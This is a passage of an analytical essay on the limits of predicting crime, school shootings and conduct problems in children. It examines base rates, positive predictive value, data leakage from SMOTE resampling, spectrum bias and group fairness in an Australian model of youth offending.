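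Caspi and colleagues chose the 207 by what they had done as adults, so nobody could have listed them at the age of three as the fifth of children who would commit four-fifths of the crime. The concentration is also not very surprising. When people were ranked by convictions alone, the top fifth had 97% of the convictions, mostly because few people have any. If exactly a fifth of a cohort had been convicted, that fifth would account for 100% of convictions, whether or not anyone could have predicted them.

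Caspi and colleagues tested prediction separately. Four childhood measures (family poverty, maltreatment, low IQ and poor self-control) predicted who would be in the top fifth for crime with an AUC of 0.77. The same measures predicted who would be in the group with several kinds of high cost with an AUC of 0.87, and a 45-minute examination at the age of three did so with an AUC of 0.79. The last two figures come from comparing the 207 people in that group only with people who were in no high-cost group. This leaves out the 449 people in between, who made up nearly half the cohort and would be the hardest for any real screening programme to classify.

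The models also included each person's sex and, for most outcomes, the time the person had spent outside New Zealand, which nobody can know when a child is three. These two variables accounted for much of the models' predictive accuracy. For injury insurance claims, the AUC was 0.74 even though the examination at three had no statistically significant relation to the outcome.

One newspaper headline read "Future criminals revealed at age three". Richie Poulton, the study's director, rejected it in an interview, *Richie Poulton on the problem* (Manhire, 2016), and said the point was to find vulnerable children and support them. He also said that, given one person from the high-cost group and one from the other, the model picks correctly 80% of the time, and that this "addresses the false positive concern". It does not address that concern, because exactly one person in each pair has the outcome,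 which makes the base rate 50%. A teacher screening a class of thirty isn't given such a pair. The imaginary model with an AUC of 0.8 would also pick correctly 80% of the time, but when it caught 60% of the cases at a base rate of 3%, more than nine in ten of its flags were false.

### School shootings

The problem is worst for school shootings, the outcome that schools most want to predict. Education Next's *Predicting the Next School Shooting May Never Be Possible* compares 145 incidents in a year with more than 130,000 American schools, or roughly one incident per 900 schools. A model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag about 13,000 schools, of which about 130 would have an incident.

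Predicting which pupil will attack is much harder. This example assumes roughly 50 million pupils and a different attacker in each of the 145 incidents. A model with 99% sensitivity and specificity, which no test of behaviour comes near, would correctly flag about 144 pupils and wrongly flag about 500,000, or about 3,500 innocent children for each attacker it identified. A flag would multiply a pupil's odds of being an attacker by 99, but only from about one in 345,000 to about one in 3,500.

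Researchers reached this conclusion soon after the Columbine killings of 1999. In *The Inherent Limits of Predicting School Violence* (2001), the psychologists Edward Mulvey and Elizabeth Cauffman argued that methods for identifying future school killers were unproven and often did more harm than good. They thought a better questionnaire would not remove the limit on prediction, partly because adolescents and their circumstances change quickly. PsychiatryOnline reported that Mary Ellen O'Toole, an FBI profiler, told a conference there was great pressure to compile a list of warning signs for school shooters, but that such a list "simply doesn't exist."

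British officials now face a similar problem with what they call violence-fixated individuals, people preoccupied with violence who have no clear ideology. The Government Office for Science's *Current evidence around the cause of violence-fixated individuals* (2026) records the views of a round table of experts. They listed early trauma, troubled families, grievances, mental illness, neurodevelopmental disorders and online activity as risk factors, and said that their combination and importance vary from case to case. They also cited an FBI study in which 25% of active shooters had a diagnosis of mental illness. The FBI warned that such a diagnosis does not predict violence because mental illness is so common. If a fifth of everyone else also had a diagnosis, learning that a person had one would multiply the odds of an attack by only 1.25. If those odds started at one in several hundred thousand,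 they would still be far too low to treat the person as a suspect.

The round table also noted that losing something protective, such as a loving attachment, often hastens the move towards violence. That loss may happen years after any screening. The experts still thought that agencies could identify such people better by sharing data. This is plausible for a person several services are already worried about, but much less plausible as a reason to score every pupil.

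In England, worried teachers can already refer a child to Prevent, the government's counter-extremism programme. According to the Children's Commissioner for England's *Violence-fixated children referred to Prevent, and then sent back again* (2026), at least 65% of the child referrals from schools and colleges went back to education settings. This figure is not a false-alarm rate, because Prevent may return a child when it finds no extremist ideology, even though the child may still be dangerous or in serious need of help. Nobody knows how many of the returned children would have hurt someone.

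The usual alternative is threat assessment. A team checks whether a pupil who has made a threat or frightened somebody has a plan or a weapon, and tries to resolve the underlying problem. *Evaluating Risk for Targeted Violence in Schools* (2001) discussed it alongside profiling, guided professional judgement and automated decision-making, all of which some American jurisdictions were already using. *Threat assessment as a school violence prevention strategy*, by the main developer of a widely used set of guidelines, also turns to threat assessment after describing the "immense difficulty" of predicting a school shooting. The developer has an interest in the method, but the reasoning holds up. Very few pupils would carry out an attack, even among those who make threats, but the team can help a bullied and furious fifteen-year-old without knowing whether that pupil is one of them.

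### Testing twice

Defenders of screening reasonably reply to the table of base rates that nobody has to act on a single flag. Screeners can use a cheap test to find a group in which the outcome is more common, then give only that group a more careful test.

In the example with 100,000 children, the first test flags 12,400, of whom 22% have the outcome. Suppose that only these children take a second test, also with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It flags 2,430 of the 2,700 true cases and 970 of the 9,700 false positives. The PPV rises from 22% to about 72%. Sensitivity falls from 90% to 81%, because the second test misses a tenth of the cases the first one found. The gain in PPV is well worth this loss, and doctors routinely accept the same trade-off when they follow a screening scan with a biopsy.

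The improvement from a second test depends on the two tests making independent errors. Among children without the outcome, those whom the first test flagged must be no more likely than the rest to be flagged by the second. This condition will often fail if the same adult supplies the information both times. An exhausted mother who overstates her son's defiance on a questionnaire will probably overstate it in an interview a month later. If the second test repeats half of the first test's false positives instead of a tenth, 4,850 of them remain and the PPV is 33%.

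Ji, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Pen-Based Graphomotor Measures for Early Identification of Attention-Related Difficulties in Preschool Children*, cite a study of 452 children aged three to five in which parents and teachers agreed little about inattention or hyperactivity. A teacher who checks a parent's flags is therefore unlikely to repeat all of the parent's mistakes, which helps remove false alarms. But the teacher will also fail to confirm many correct flags, particularly for children whose difficulties show mainly at home, so sensitivity will fall below 81%. Ji and colleagues would like to add a recording of how a child moves a pen while drawing or tracing, because it doesn't depend on any adult's opinion. They accept that researchers must first show that this measure is reliable, so it can't yet be used as a second stage.

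A more basic problem with the biopsy comparison is that a tumour is either there or not on the day of the test, while violence at 19 has not yet happened when a child is eight, so no examination of the child can confirm it. A careful interview can establish whether a child has conduct problems now, and two-stage screening for present difficulties makes good sense. In a forecast, both stages lack the same information about later events. A member of the Ministry of Justice's own advisory panel warned that children change fast between 11 and 15 and that earlier trends may not continue. For forecasts over ten years, nobody has come close to achieving a second stage with 90% sensitivity and specificity and errors independent of the first.

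### When a false alarm costs little

The other reply is that a false alarm may not matter much when the response to it is mild. If a flag leads only to an offer of help, a PPV of 20% or even 10% might be acceptable.

This can be made exact. Let B be the benefit that a flag brings to a child who would otherwise have the outcome, and let H be the harm it does to a child who would not. For a child whose risk is p, a flag does more good than harm on average if

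p × B > (1 − p) × H

and rearranging gives

p > H / (H + B)

If the harm of a false flag equals the benefit of a correct one, the risk threshold for flagging a child is 50%. This is Meehl and Rosen's standard, since they counted every error as equally bad. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold falls to 10%. The threshold applies to each child's own risk, so an average PPV of 20% does not justify every flag. Some children who score just above the tool's cutoff may have a risk of 5%.

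Butler and colleagues argue that false positives "may be less of a concern" because the aim is prevention, and they propose that a high score should lead to a fuller assessment rather than directly to treatment. Their 8% threshold implies accepting up to 11.5 false flags for each correct one (92 divided by 8). At that rate, the model's 94 correct flags justify up to 1,081 false ones. It made only 656, so it does better than flagging nobody. It also does better than flagging everyone. At the 25% threshold, each correct flag justifies only three false ones. The model made two correct flags and six false ones, so it does no better than flagging nobody. These results are consistent with the net benefit that Butler and colleagues report for thresholds below 20%.

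The paper estimates that the model would identify up to 4 true positives in every 100 children, or 2,187 infants a year in Ireland, but its own counts give 94 in 6,021, or about 1.6 in 100. At that rate, the model would find about 850 infants a year in Ireland and would have to flag about 6,800 to do so. The paper does say that before anyone uses the model, it needs a better PPV, testing on other populations and trials of whether families accept it.

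The valuation is the weak point, because it comes from outside the model. B depends on how often the help works. Suppose a bad outcome costs a child 100 units of well-being, and a parenting programme prevents it for one in ten of the children who would have had it. Then B is 10. If a needless flag costs a child one unit, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. If the programme prevents the outcome for only one in fifty, B is 2 and the threshold rises to 33%, higher than the predicted risk of any child in the ALSPAC sample. Butler and colleagues assume that unnecessary support "would not cause harm", but this is not true of every programme, and harmless support can still be ineffective.

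If the help is harmless, there is also no reason to screen. As H approaches zero, so does the threshold. The lowest predicted risk in the ALSPAC sample was about 2%, so once the threshold falls below that, every baby qualifies for help. A government that believes its parenting classes are harmless and useful should offer them to all parents without scoring any child. Scarcity can still justify ranking children. If there are 750 places for 6,021 families, a model that finds 94 of the later cases makes better use of them than a lottery, which would find about 38. This is a reasonable argument for a limited use of the model, but it works only if the families who get a place are glad to have it.

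The rule doesn't specify whose benefit counts in B. If B includes the benefit to people whom a child might one day hurt, it grows, the threshold falls, and the government may flag many more harmless children to protect others. France's ethics committee rejected this trade-off in 2007. The harm also depends on who receives the flag. A health visitor's offer of support might do a ninth as much harm to the wrong child as it does good to the right one, which makes 10% a reasonable threshold. If the list goes to the police instead, and an officer's visit does as much harm to the wrong child as good to the right one, the threshold is 50%. No child in the ALSPAC sample had a predicted risk above 26%, so the model would flag nobody at that threshold.

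## Why published accuracy figures do not carry over to ordinary classrooms

A model can have high published accuracy and still be subject to the base-rate problem. Berluti and colleagues report that their model predicted conduct problems one, two and three years ahead with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.98. The model was a random forest, a large set of decision trees that are each trained on a random part of the data and whose votes are combined to classify each child. Its precision (PPV) and recall (sensitivity) were both about 0.92, which means that about 92 of every 100 flags in the study were correct. A school using the model in an ordinary classroom should expect about 40 of every 100 flags, at most, to be correct.

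The gap between published accuracy and accuracy in classrooms comes from the usual steps of building a clinical prediction model. Researchers recruit a cohort, choose the inputs, decide which children count as cases and which as controls, balance the two groups, and train and test the model. At each step, a defensible choice can raise the published figure without making the model more useful to a school.

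### Recruiting the children and choosing the inputs

The children came from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study, which recruited 11,875 American nine- and ten-year-olds at 21 sites. Berluti and colleagues used 3,517 of them, taking one child per family and requiring a parent's ratings from every yearly visit and brain scans of good enough quality. These rules exclude families who miss appointments and children who can't lie still in a scanner, so the exclusions are not random. In *Predicting the onset of mental health problems in adolescents*, Hou, Mortel and colleagues (2025) reported that requiring usable scans in the same cohort removed 36% of the children who later developed conduct problems, against 30% of the controls. That difference is modest, but a school also has to score the children who are too restless to scan.

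The choice of inputs matters more. Berluti and colleagues gave the model each child's conduct disorder and oppositional defiant disorder scores at the start of the study, taken from the same parent checklist that later supplied the outcome. In the first year, the two scores together made up about 28% of the model's "feature importance", a measure of how much each input contributes to sorting the children. Only prosocial behaviour, such as sharing and helping, ranked above both.

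Early symptoms can raise a rule's measured accuracy, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 children score above the cut-off this year, that 36 of them still do next year, and that 24 other children newly cross it. A rule that predicts the same 60 children for next year would have a PPV of 60% and a sensitivity of 60%, and it would wrongly flag only 24 of the 940 children without the outcome. But it would miss every new case and find only children whose parents had already reported the problem. Because a parent fills in the checklist both times, some of the apparent predictive accuracy may also come from consistency in how that parent answers questionnaires.

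Hou and colleagues attempted a harder prediction: which children below the cut-off at the start would cross it within two years. They used the same checklist and cut-off as Berluti's study. For conduct problems, their AUC was 0.82 on children held back for testing. A version that used only checklist answers scored 0.78 in a second group of 92 cases and 3,036 controls. Given one child who is a case and one who is not, Berluti's model ranks the wrong child higher two or three times in 100, and Hou's does so about 20 times. The studies also differ in that Hou and colleagues predicted conduct problems separately from oppositional defiance and excluded children who had already used mental health services. Even so, Berluti's AUC of 0.98 probably depends in large part on children whose difficulties were already on record.

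Machine learning also added little in Hou's study, where adding up the points on the most informative checklist items worked as well as the random forest. When Hou and colleagues set the threshold on this sum to flag fewer than 10% of the second group's controls, it caught 41% to 71% of new cases, depending on which of six kinds of problem they were predicting. For 92 cases and 3,036 controls, that means 38 to 65 correct flags and about 300 false ones, a PPV of roughly 11% to 18%.

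### Controls with the middle left out

De Lacy and Ramshaw (2023), in *Selectively predicting the onset of ADHD, oppositional defiant disorder, and conduct disorder*, also used the ABCD cohort and avoided some of these faults. They predicted new cases separately, and they kept symptoms out of the inputs because symptoms tend "to inflate predictive performance". Before processing the data, they set aside 30% of the children for testing. An automated search then went through 5,777 candidate inputs and settled on five for new conduct disorder:

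- how well the parent and child got along;
- total sleep disturbance;
- trouble moving between sleep and waking;
- whether the child had ever received mental health or substance use services;
- a scan measurement of the left hippocampus.

"Conduct disorder" here meant that a parent had rated the child high for rule-breaking. On children in the test set, the model had an accuracy of 90%, a precision of 85%, a recall of 92% and an AUC of 0.92.

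De Lacy and Ramshaw's choice of controls keeps their accuracy figures from carrying over to ordinary classrooms. They built a balanced sample in which the controls were children of the same age and sex with the lowest rule-breaking scores available. This left out the children in between, such as a ten-year-old who argues, sleeps badly and sometimes lies but stays below the cut-off. A model is likely to flag such a child wrongly.

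Suppose 30 of a school's 1,000 children will develop the outcome and a model catches 24 of them. The other 970 fall into three equal groups, and the model wrongly flags 2% of the easy children, 10% of the middling ones and 30% of the difficult ones. A researcher who takes controls only from the easy group will measure a false positive rate of 2% and might expect 19 false flags in the whole school, for a PPV of about 55%. The real false positive rate is 14%, so the school gets 136 false flags and a PPV of 15%. Epidemiologists call this spectrum bias, and a separate test set doesn't remove it if the test controls are just as easy.

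A realistic base rate for new cases is about 3%. In Hou's study, 403 of 11,876 children (3.4%) newly crossed the cut-off for conduct problems within two years. If half of de Lacy and Ramshaw's test children were cases, the model's reported precision and recall imply a specificity of about 84%. The PPV would then be 15% at a base rate of 3% and 18% at 3.6%. The reported accuracy fits better with a test set in which about 42% of children were cases, which gives a specificity of 89% and a PPV of 20% to 23%. Both estimates are too generous because they assume the model would make no more mistakes with middling children than with the easiest ones.

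### Balancing the groups

An algorithm that maximises accuracy on a rare outcome may flag nobody, so researchers often balance the groups with and without the outcome before training. Berluti and colleagues did this with a two-stage method called SMOTE-ENN.

SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, makes artificial cases. It takes a real child with conduct problems, finds the most similar children who also have them, and creates a new record somewhere between the child's record and that of one of these neighbours. If one boy scores 4 for family conflict and his neighbour scores 6, the artificial boy might score 5.3, with his other scores also in between. ENN, or edited nearest neighbours, then deletes records whose closest neighbours mostly belong to the other group, which makes the boundary between the groups cleaner.

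In the first-year data, 234 children were cases and 3,283 were not. To make the groups equal, SMOTE would have to create about 3,050 artificial cases, or 13 for every real one.

Rebalancing is legitimate in training, but it distorts the risk that the model assigns to a child. Because half the children in the rebalanced data are cases, the model gives a risk of 50% to a child whose answers are no more typical of cases than of controls. In a school where 6% of children are cases, that child's real risk is 6%. A predicted risk of 90% means that the child's answers multiply the odds by nine. In the same school, this raises the odds from 6:94 to 54:94, a real risk of about 36%. Such percentages have to be corrected before a teacher sees them.

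### How test data leak into training

Berluti and colleagues tested their model by ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the records into ten parts, trains the model on nine and tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has served as the test. The estimate is fair only if no information from the test part has influenced the training. Such influence is called data leakage, and *Data leakage detection in machine learning code* (2025) gives applying SMOTE before the split as an example.

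If researchers rebalance the data before splitting it, an artificial record in the test set will usually closely resemble records in the training set, including those of the real children whose scores SMOTE blended to create it. This inflates the measured accuracy because the model is tested on cases nearly identical to those it was trained on. ENN inflates it further by removing borderline children, who would have been the hardest to classify, from the test set.

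Berluti and colleagues leave the details of SMOTE-ENN to a supplement, and they do not state in the article whether they rebalanced the records before or after making the ten parts. With 234 cases among 3,517 children, their reported precision and recall of 0.92 would mean about 19 missed cases and 19 false flags, for an accuracy of about 99%, but they report 92%. By their own definitions, precision, recall and accuracy can all be about 92% only if about half of the tested records were cases. They therefore seem to have tested the model on rebalanced records, and the simplest way to do that is to rebalance all the records before making the ten parts.

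How much this would inflate the result depends on the data. *Joint use of over- and under-sampling techniques and cross-validation* (2015) compared the correct and incorrect order of resampling and cross-validation on real datasets. The incorrect order raised the AUC by as much as 0.23 in a small lung dataset and hardly at all in very large ones. Removing surplus controls instead of creating artificial cases caused no bias.

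A cancer study is closer to the ABCD data in sample size and in how rare the outcome is. *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics* (2024) describes how Liu and colleagues tried to identify 212 patients with lung metastases among 9,738 with thyroid cancer, and resampled before training. Their AUC was 0.99 when they added cases and 0.85 when they discarded controls. *XAI-Driven Intrusion Detection for Internet of Things Networks* (2026) tested SMOTE-ENN itself, though on network traffic. Applying it before splitting the data raised accuracy by seven to nine percentage points.

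None of these studies measures the bias in Berluti's model, but one of its results is consistent with leakage. The random forest reached an accuracy of 91% to 92%, compared with 80% to 84% for logistic regression, which can't memorise small neighbourhoods of similar records as a random forest can. When Hou and colleagues used checklist answers from the same cohort, the two methods did about equally well. The random forest may also have found real patterns that a simpler method misses. Anyone with access to the ABCD data could test for leakage by repeating the analysis and rebalancing only the training data.

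The published precision of 92% applies to a population in which half the children have conduct problems. Berluti and colleagues put the prevalence at 5.7%, or 57 children in 1,000. Even if the leakage is harmless and the model keeps its sensitivity and specificity, its precision would be much lower at that prevalence. With sensitivity and specificity of 90%, it would flag 51 children correctly and 94 incorrectly, a precision of 35%. At 92%, it would flag 52 correctly and 75 incorrectly, a precision of 41%.

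| | Children the model had to find | Share of cases in the test | AUC | Estimated PPV at a realistic base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berluti and colleagues | All cases, old and new | About 50% | 0.97–0.98 | 35–41% |
| De Lacy and Ramshaw | New cases | About 42–50% | 0.92 | 15–23% |
| Hou and colleagues, second group | New cases | 3% | 0.78 | 11–18% |

The first positive predictive value (PPV) is the highest partly because old cases are easier to find and make the outcome more common. The other two better indicate what a school would gain from a forecast.

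Leakage can also happen when researchers choose the inputs. Çağır, Kurban and Özmen (2026), in *Machine Learning–Based Classification of Conduct Disorder Comorbidity in Youth With ADHD*, studied 138 adolescents in Turkey who had attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, 38 of whom also had conduct disorder. They ranked 99 variables on the complete dataset before cross-validation, and they acknowledge that this may make their main results optimistic. With the 20 best variables, one algorithm had an AUC of 0.90. With all 99, its AUC was 0.77 and it found only three of the 38 cases. Some of the improvement is real, because useless variables add noise, but some may come from using the test children to pick the variables.

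Çağır and colleagues compared 30 combinations of algorithm and variables and highlighted the most accurate, at 87%. A model that flagged nobody would have been 72% accurate, and the highlighted model missed 16 of the 38 cases. Its best inputs included absence from school and disciplinary punishment, which may result from conduct disorder rather than warn of it. Çağır and colleagues say that the model should not be used to predict future conduct disorder.

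### What brain scans and faces added

Brain scans added almost nothing to Berluti's model. No brain measurement accounted for more than about half a percent of the total importance, and a version with ten inputs and no scans had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.97. Berluti and colleagues also trained a "brain-based" model, which had an AUC of 0.93 to 0.94, but it still received the children's early conduct disorder and oppositional defiant disorder scores. Brain measurements made up only a fifth to a third of its total importance, depending on the year.

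De Lacy and Ramshaw ran a stricter test using only scans and got an AUC of 0.81 for new conduct disorder. But they compared the cases with the same very well-behaved controls, matched only for age and sex. Hou and colleagues also matched for IQ and parents' education, so their models could gain little from scan differences linked to either. Their scan-only models had AUCs below 0.6 for all six kinds of problem, not much better than chance.

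Other researchers have looked for a marker of callous-unemotional traits in how children read faces. One theory holds that in children with these traits, the amygdala, a brain region involved in responding to threat and distress, reacts too weakly to frightened or sad expressions, so another person's distress does not restrain their aggression. If so, a test of emotion recognition might identify these children without asking anyone whether the child feels guilt.

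Pauli, Kohls and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning classification of conduct disorder*, tested whether emotion recognition could identify conduct disorder in 1,263 young people aged 9 to 18. Participants saw faces that blended two emotions, such as 90% anger and 10% happiness, and chose the word that fitted best. The classifier used their accuracy on six emotions at two strengths. It separated young people with conduct disorder from typical ones with 62% accuracy, averaged over the two groups, where guessing would give 50%. It classified about half of those with conduct disorder as typical. At a base rate of 3%, the same error rates would give a PPV of about 6%, meaning that about 6% of the young people it flagged would have the disorder.

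Within the conduct disorder group, the classifier correctly told high from low callous-unemotional traits 52% of the time, no better than chance. This failure is informative because Pauli and colleagues had made the task easier by leaving out the 199 young people with middling scores. The result gives schools no reason to use such a test, but it does not refute the theory, since a test with still photographs of one face may miss what happens when a real person cries.

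A later study, *Machine learning reveals sex differences in distinguishing between conduct-disordered and neurotypical youth* (2025), added tasks on learning and controlling emotions. It included 542 young people with conduct disorder and 710 controls. Accuracy was still only about 60%, though the disorder was identified better in girls than in boys.

### Violence prediction more widely

The same faults are common in research on violence. *Machine learning for violence prediction* (Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies that described 40 models, mostly of adults in prisons, hospitals or the criminal courts. AUCs ranged from 0.50 to 0.98. The review rated 31 of the studies (82%) at high risk of bias on PROBAST, a standard checklist, mainly because of problems in their data analysis.

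Many models were built with too few violent people for the number of variables. With enough variables, a flexible model can find a chance combination that picks out nearly every violent person in a small sample, but that combination will not recur in the next sample. Kozhevnikova and colleagues follow guidance that complex methods need more than 20 cases per candidate variable. Only six of the 40 models had that many, and half had fewer than ten. One model of violence among hospital patients had an AUC of 0.91 with 26 violent patients and 67 variables. Berluti and colleagues had about five cases for each of the 51 measures they started with.

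Only three studies (8%) reported external validation, which means testing a finished model on people from another place or a later period, and every AUC fell. A model of violent reoffending within six months fell from an AUC of 0.85 to 0.69 at a different site, and its two-year version fell from 0.78 to 0.68. Another American model fell from 0.81 to 0.77 when tested on people from a later period. These drops suggest how much a school should discount a figure that has never been externally validated, but three studies are too few to set a standard discount.

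Models that read free text have the same problems. The review includes several that worked from police reports or medical notes. One used BERT, an early language model from Google, to predict violence and threats against healthcare staff from clinical notes, and had an AUC of 0.78. A Dutch model of violence by hospital patients had 0.79, a Taiwanese one 0.69, and an Australian model of partner violence 0.65. The best result, 0.98, came from a small American study with 54 violent cases, and it fell to 0.91 at another site, which is still very high. Newer language models can extract far more from a pupil's essays or a recorded interview than BERT could, but researchers will still need labelled cases to show that what the models extract predicts violence, and serious violence by children is rare.

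Kozhevnikova and colleagues conclude that none of the 40 models is fit for use. They also note that complex methods seldom beat ordinary regression on routine records, and would reserve those methods for data with many interacting measurements.

### What a trustworthy validation would report

To test a finished model convincingly, researchers would use it in schools that had no part in building it, score every child there, including those in the middle range and those with other difficulties, and report how many children they lost from the study and why. *Comment on Iacobescu et al* (2026), a critique of a heart-disease model with deceptively good results, gives the basic rule for building the model, which is to set aside the test data before any resampling, rescaling or selection of variables, and to add artificial cases only to the training data.

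The researchers would fix the threshold in advance and publish the four counts behind every percentage: correct flags, false flags, missed cases and children correctly not flagged. A reader could then work out the PPV for a school with a different base rate. The researchers would also report calibration, which only eight of the 38 violence studies did. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 20 of every 100 children it gives a 20% risk go on to have the outcome. TRIPOD+AI, the current reporting guideline for prediction models, also recommends reporting calibration.

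A trial has to be large to measure sensitivity precisely when few children are cases. At a base rate of 3%, a trial with 1,000 children contains about 30 cases. If the model finds 24 of them, its measured sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 90%. Getting 100 cases takes more than 3,000 children, and comparing error rates for boys and girls or for different ethnic groups takes even more.

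For conduct problems, the outcome rating should come from someone other than the parent who supplied the inputs, such as a teacher or clinician who has not seen the model's score. The researchers should report results for new cases separately and compare the model with two cheap alternatives, last year's list of children in difficulty and a simple sum of questionnaire answers. If the model can't find new cases better than the sum does, a school has no reason to buy it.

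## Predicting youth offending from linked government records

In *Predicting first criminal justice contact before age 18*, Kim and Cheng (2025) of the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research (BOCSAR), an Australian state agency, tested how well a government can predict future offending from records it already holds. Their study avoids several faults that inflate published accuracy. It covers nearly all the state's children, including those at medium risk, keeps the natural base rate, and tests each model on children born after those in its training data.

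The cohort was 259,160 people born in New South Wales between 1998 and 2000 who lived to 18. Kim and Cheng built 415 variables from the records of seven agencies, which cover births, child protection, housing, police, health, schools, literacy and numeracy tests, and fines. Many variables describe the parents, whose records went back up to ten years before the birth. The outcome was a proven offence before age 18, which could be a formal caution, a referral to a youth justice conference or a finding in court. By this measure, 13,312 offended, a base rate of 5.1%.

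Kim and Cheng trained 18 models, one for each age from birth to 17. The model for age 12, for example, used only records made before a child's twelfth birthday and left out children who already had a proven offence. It therefore predicts a first offence without using past offences, which are usually among the best predictors.

All the models use XGBoost (Extreme Gradient Boosting), a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, whereas a random forest trains its trees separately. The first tree makes a rough prediction for every child. Each later tree is trained to correct the errors that remain, and the final score is the first prediction plus all the corrections. Suppose the first tree gives a low risk to every child with no child protection reports. If some of those children offend, and many of the offenders had been suspended from school, the next tree can raise the scores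 of suspended children.

The model was trained on the oldest 80% of the cohort and tested on the youngest 20%. This is only somewhat closer to real use than a random split, because the test children were born in roughly the last seven months of 2000 and grew up under the same police, schools and laws as the training children. A government that adopted the model now would apply it to children born a quarter of a century later.

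### What the models found

The AUC ranged from 0.74 to 0.83 across the 18 ages. That compares well with the average of 0.74 that Kim and Cheng cite from a review of 79 models of reoffending. Accuracy was about 95%, but Kim and Cheng point out that a model flagging nobody would match it. The PPV ranged from 32% to 55%.

At birth, the model flags about 950 babies a year, and 454 of them go on to offend, out of roughly 4,130 future offenders. With about 86,400 births a year in the cohort, the full table is approximately this:

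| | Proven offence before 18 | No proven offence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged at birth | 454 | 496 | 950 |
| Not flagged | 3,676 | 81,774 | 85,450 |
| Total | 4,130 | 82,270 | 86,400 |

The figure of 4,130 is a little lower than the cohort's average of about 4,440 a year (13,312 offenders over three years). Offending may have been rarer among the later-born test children. The difference hardly affects the results.

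The PPV is 48%, so a flagged baby is about ten times as likely to offend as the average baby. But the sensitivity is only 11%, so the model misses nearly nine in ten future offenders. It also makes 4,172 errors, while flagging nobody would make 4,130, so it narrowly fails Meehl and Rosen's test.

The models flagged few children partly because Kim and Cheng chose them by accuracy. Accuracy counts every error equally, which amounts to flagging only children whose risk is above 50%, and very few newborns have a risk that high.

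Sensitivity peaks at 21%, at age 12 according to the bulletin's abstract but at age nine according to a later passage. At that peak, the agencies' additional records about the child roughly double the share of future offenders the model can identify, but it still misses about four in five. After age 14, the models identify almost no future offenders, yet about 60% of the children who offended first did so at 15 or later. Many of them may resemble Moffitt's adolescence-limited offenders, who show few warning signs earlier in childhood.

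The main predictors change with age. At birth and at ages five and ten, the two strongest are being Aboriginal, which raises the predicted risk by about 9 percentage points on average, and being male, which raises it by about 5. (Kim and Cheng use "Aboriginal" to include Torres Strait Islanders.) Child protection reports, a mother who smoked in pregnancy, parents who were not married and disability support at school have smaller effects. By 15, nearly all the strongest predictors involve school suspensions, including suspensions for disobedience and aggression.

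None of these predictors necessarily causes offending. Kim and Cheng think a mother's smoking is probably a sign of wider disadvantage, and they warn that schools differ in how readily they suspend pupils. A model can also easily learn something useless from gaps in its data. Babies whose mothers lived in Queensland had a lower predicted risk at birth, probably because the study did not include Queensland's records, which would contain any offences they later committed at home.

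### The results for Aboriginal children

About 26% of the Aboriginal children in the cohort had a proven offence before 18. Kim and Cheng put the figure for other children at about 5%, though the overall rate of 5.1% implies something nearer 4%. The models flagged roughly 20% to 30% of Aboriginal children and fewer than 1% of the others, a far larger difference than the one in offending. At every age from birth to six, and at ten, more than 99% of the flagged children were Aboriginal.

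Nearly all the babies the birth model flags are therefore Aboriginal; at most six of the 950 are not. If the model flags a quarter of Aboriginal babies, about 3,800 are born each year, of whom about 990 will offend. That leaves about 3,100 future offenders who are not Aboriginal, about three-quarters of the total. The model flags nearly half of the Aboriginal children who will offend and almost none of the other future offenders.

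The use of a single threshold largely explains this. Suppose the model flags a child whose risk is at least 50%. An Aboriginal baby starts at 26%, so information that triples the odds is enough. Any other baby starts at about 4%, so the odds have to rise 24-fold. A father's police record and a mother's smoking might triple the odds, but almost nothing in a newborn's file could raise them 24-fold.

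In its short summary of the study, BOCSAR says the models "perform poorly for Aboriginal children", because accuracy for them was up to 22% lower. This is slightly misleading, because most of the gap in accuracy comes from the base rates. Flagging no one would be correct for 96% of the other children but only 74% of the Aboriginal children. The AUC was about the same for both groups, and so was the PPV, which means a flag on an Aboriginal child was about as reliable as the average flag. The harm lies in how many Aboriginal children were wrongly flagged.

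Kim and Cheng measure that harm with the false positive rate, but they define it in two ways. In the methods section it is the share of non-offenders who are flagged, which is the usual definition, while in the results it is the number of false flags as a share of the whole group, including offenders. The rate for Aboriginal children is between 10% and 20% by the second definition. It is higher by the usual one, which leaves the 26% who offended out of the denominator. In the reconstruction of the birth model above, false flags amount to 13% of all Aboriginal children, but nearly 18% of those who never offend. For other children, both rates are close to zero.

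The importance of Aboriginality as a predictor at birth may be partly an artefact. Kim and Cheng write that each model used only information available at the time. But they classed people as Aboriginal according to how many records across the linked datasets identified them that way, and they seem to have included records made at any age. People who deal with more agencies, including the justice system, have more chances to meet this definition. If later records were counted, the birth model used a little information about the future.

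The 26% figure counts proven offences, so it also reflects any difference in how closely the police watch Aboriginal and other children. Kim and Cheng accept that heavier surveillance may be part of the explanation. They add that the files contain little about what protects a child, such as cultural connection and family and community support.

### Why equal treatment in every respect is impossible

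In 2016 Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that some of the conflict between groups comes from arithmetic and not from a badly built model. When two groups have different base rates, no imperfect model that flags anyone correctly can have the same PPV, the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate in both. Chouldechova's version follows from the definitions:

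false positive rate = base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

If two groups have the same PPV and sensitivity, their false positive rates depend only on their base rates, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate.

In a hypothetical example, a model has a sensitivity of 40% and a PPV of 50% in each of two groups of 1,000 children, one with a base rate of 25% and the other with a base rate of 5%.

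| | Group A (25%) | Group B (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Will offend | 250 | 50 |
| Will not offend | 750 | 950 |
| Correct flags | 100 | 20 |
| False flags | 100 | 20 |
| False positive rate | 13.3% | 2.1% |

Flagged children are equally likely to offend in both groups, and the model flags the same share of future offenders in each. But a child who will never offend is more than six times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

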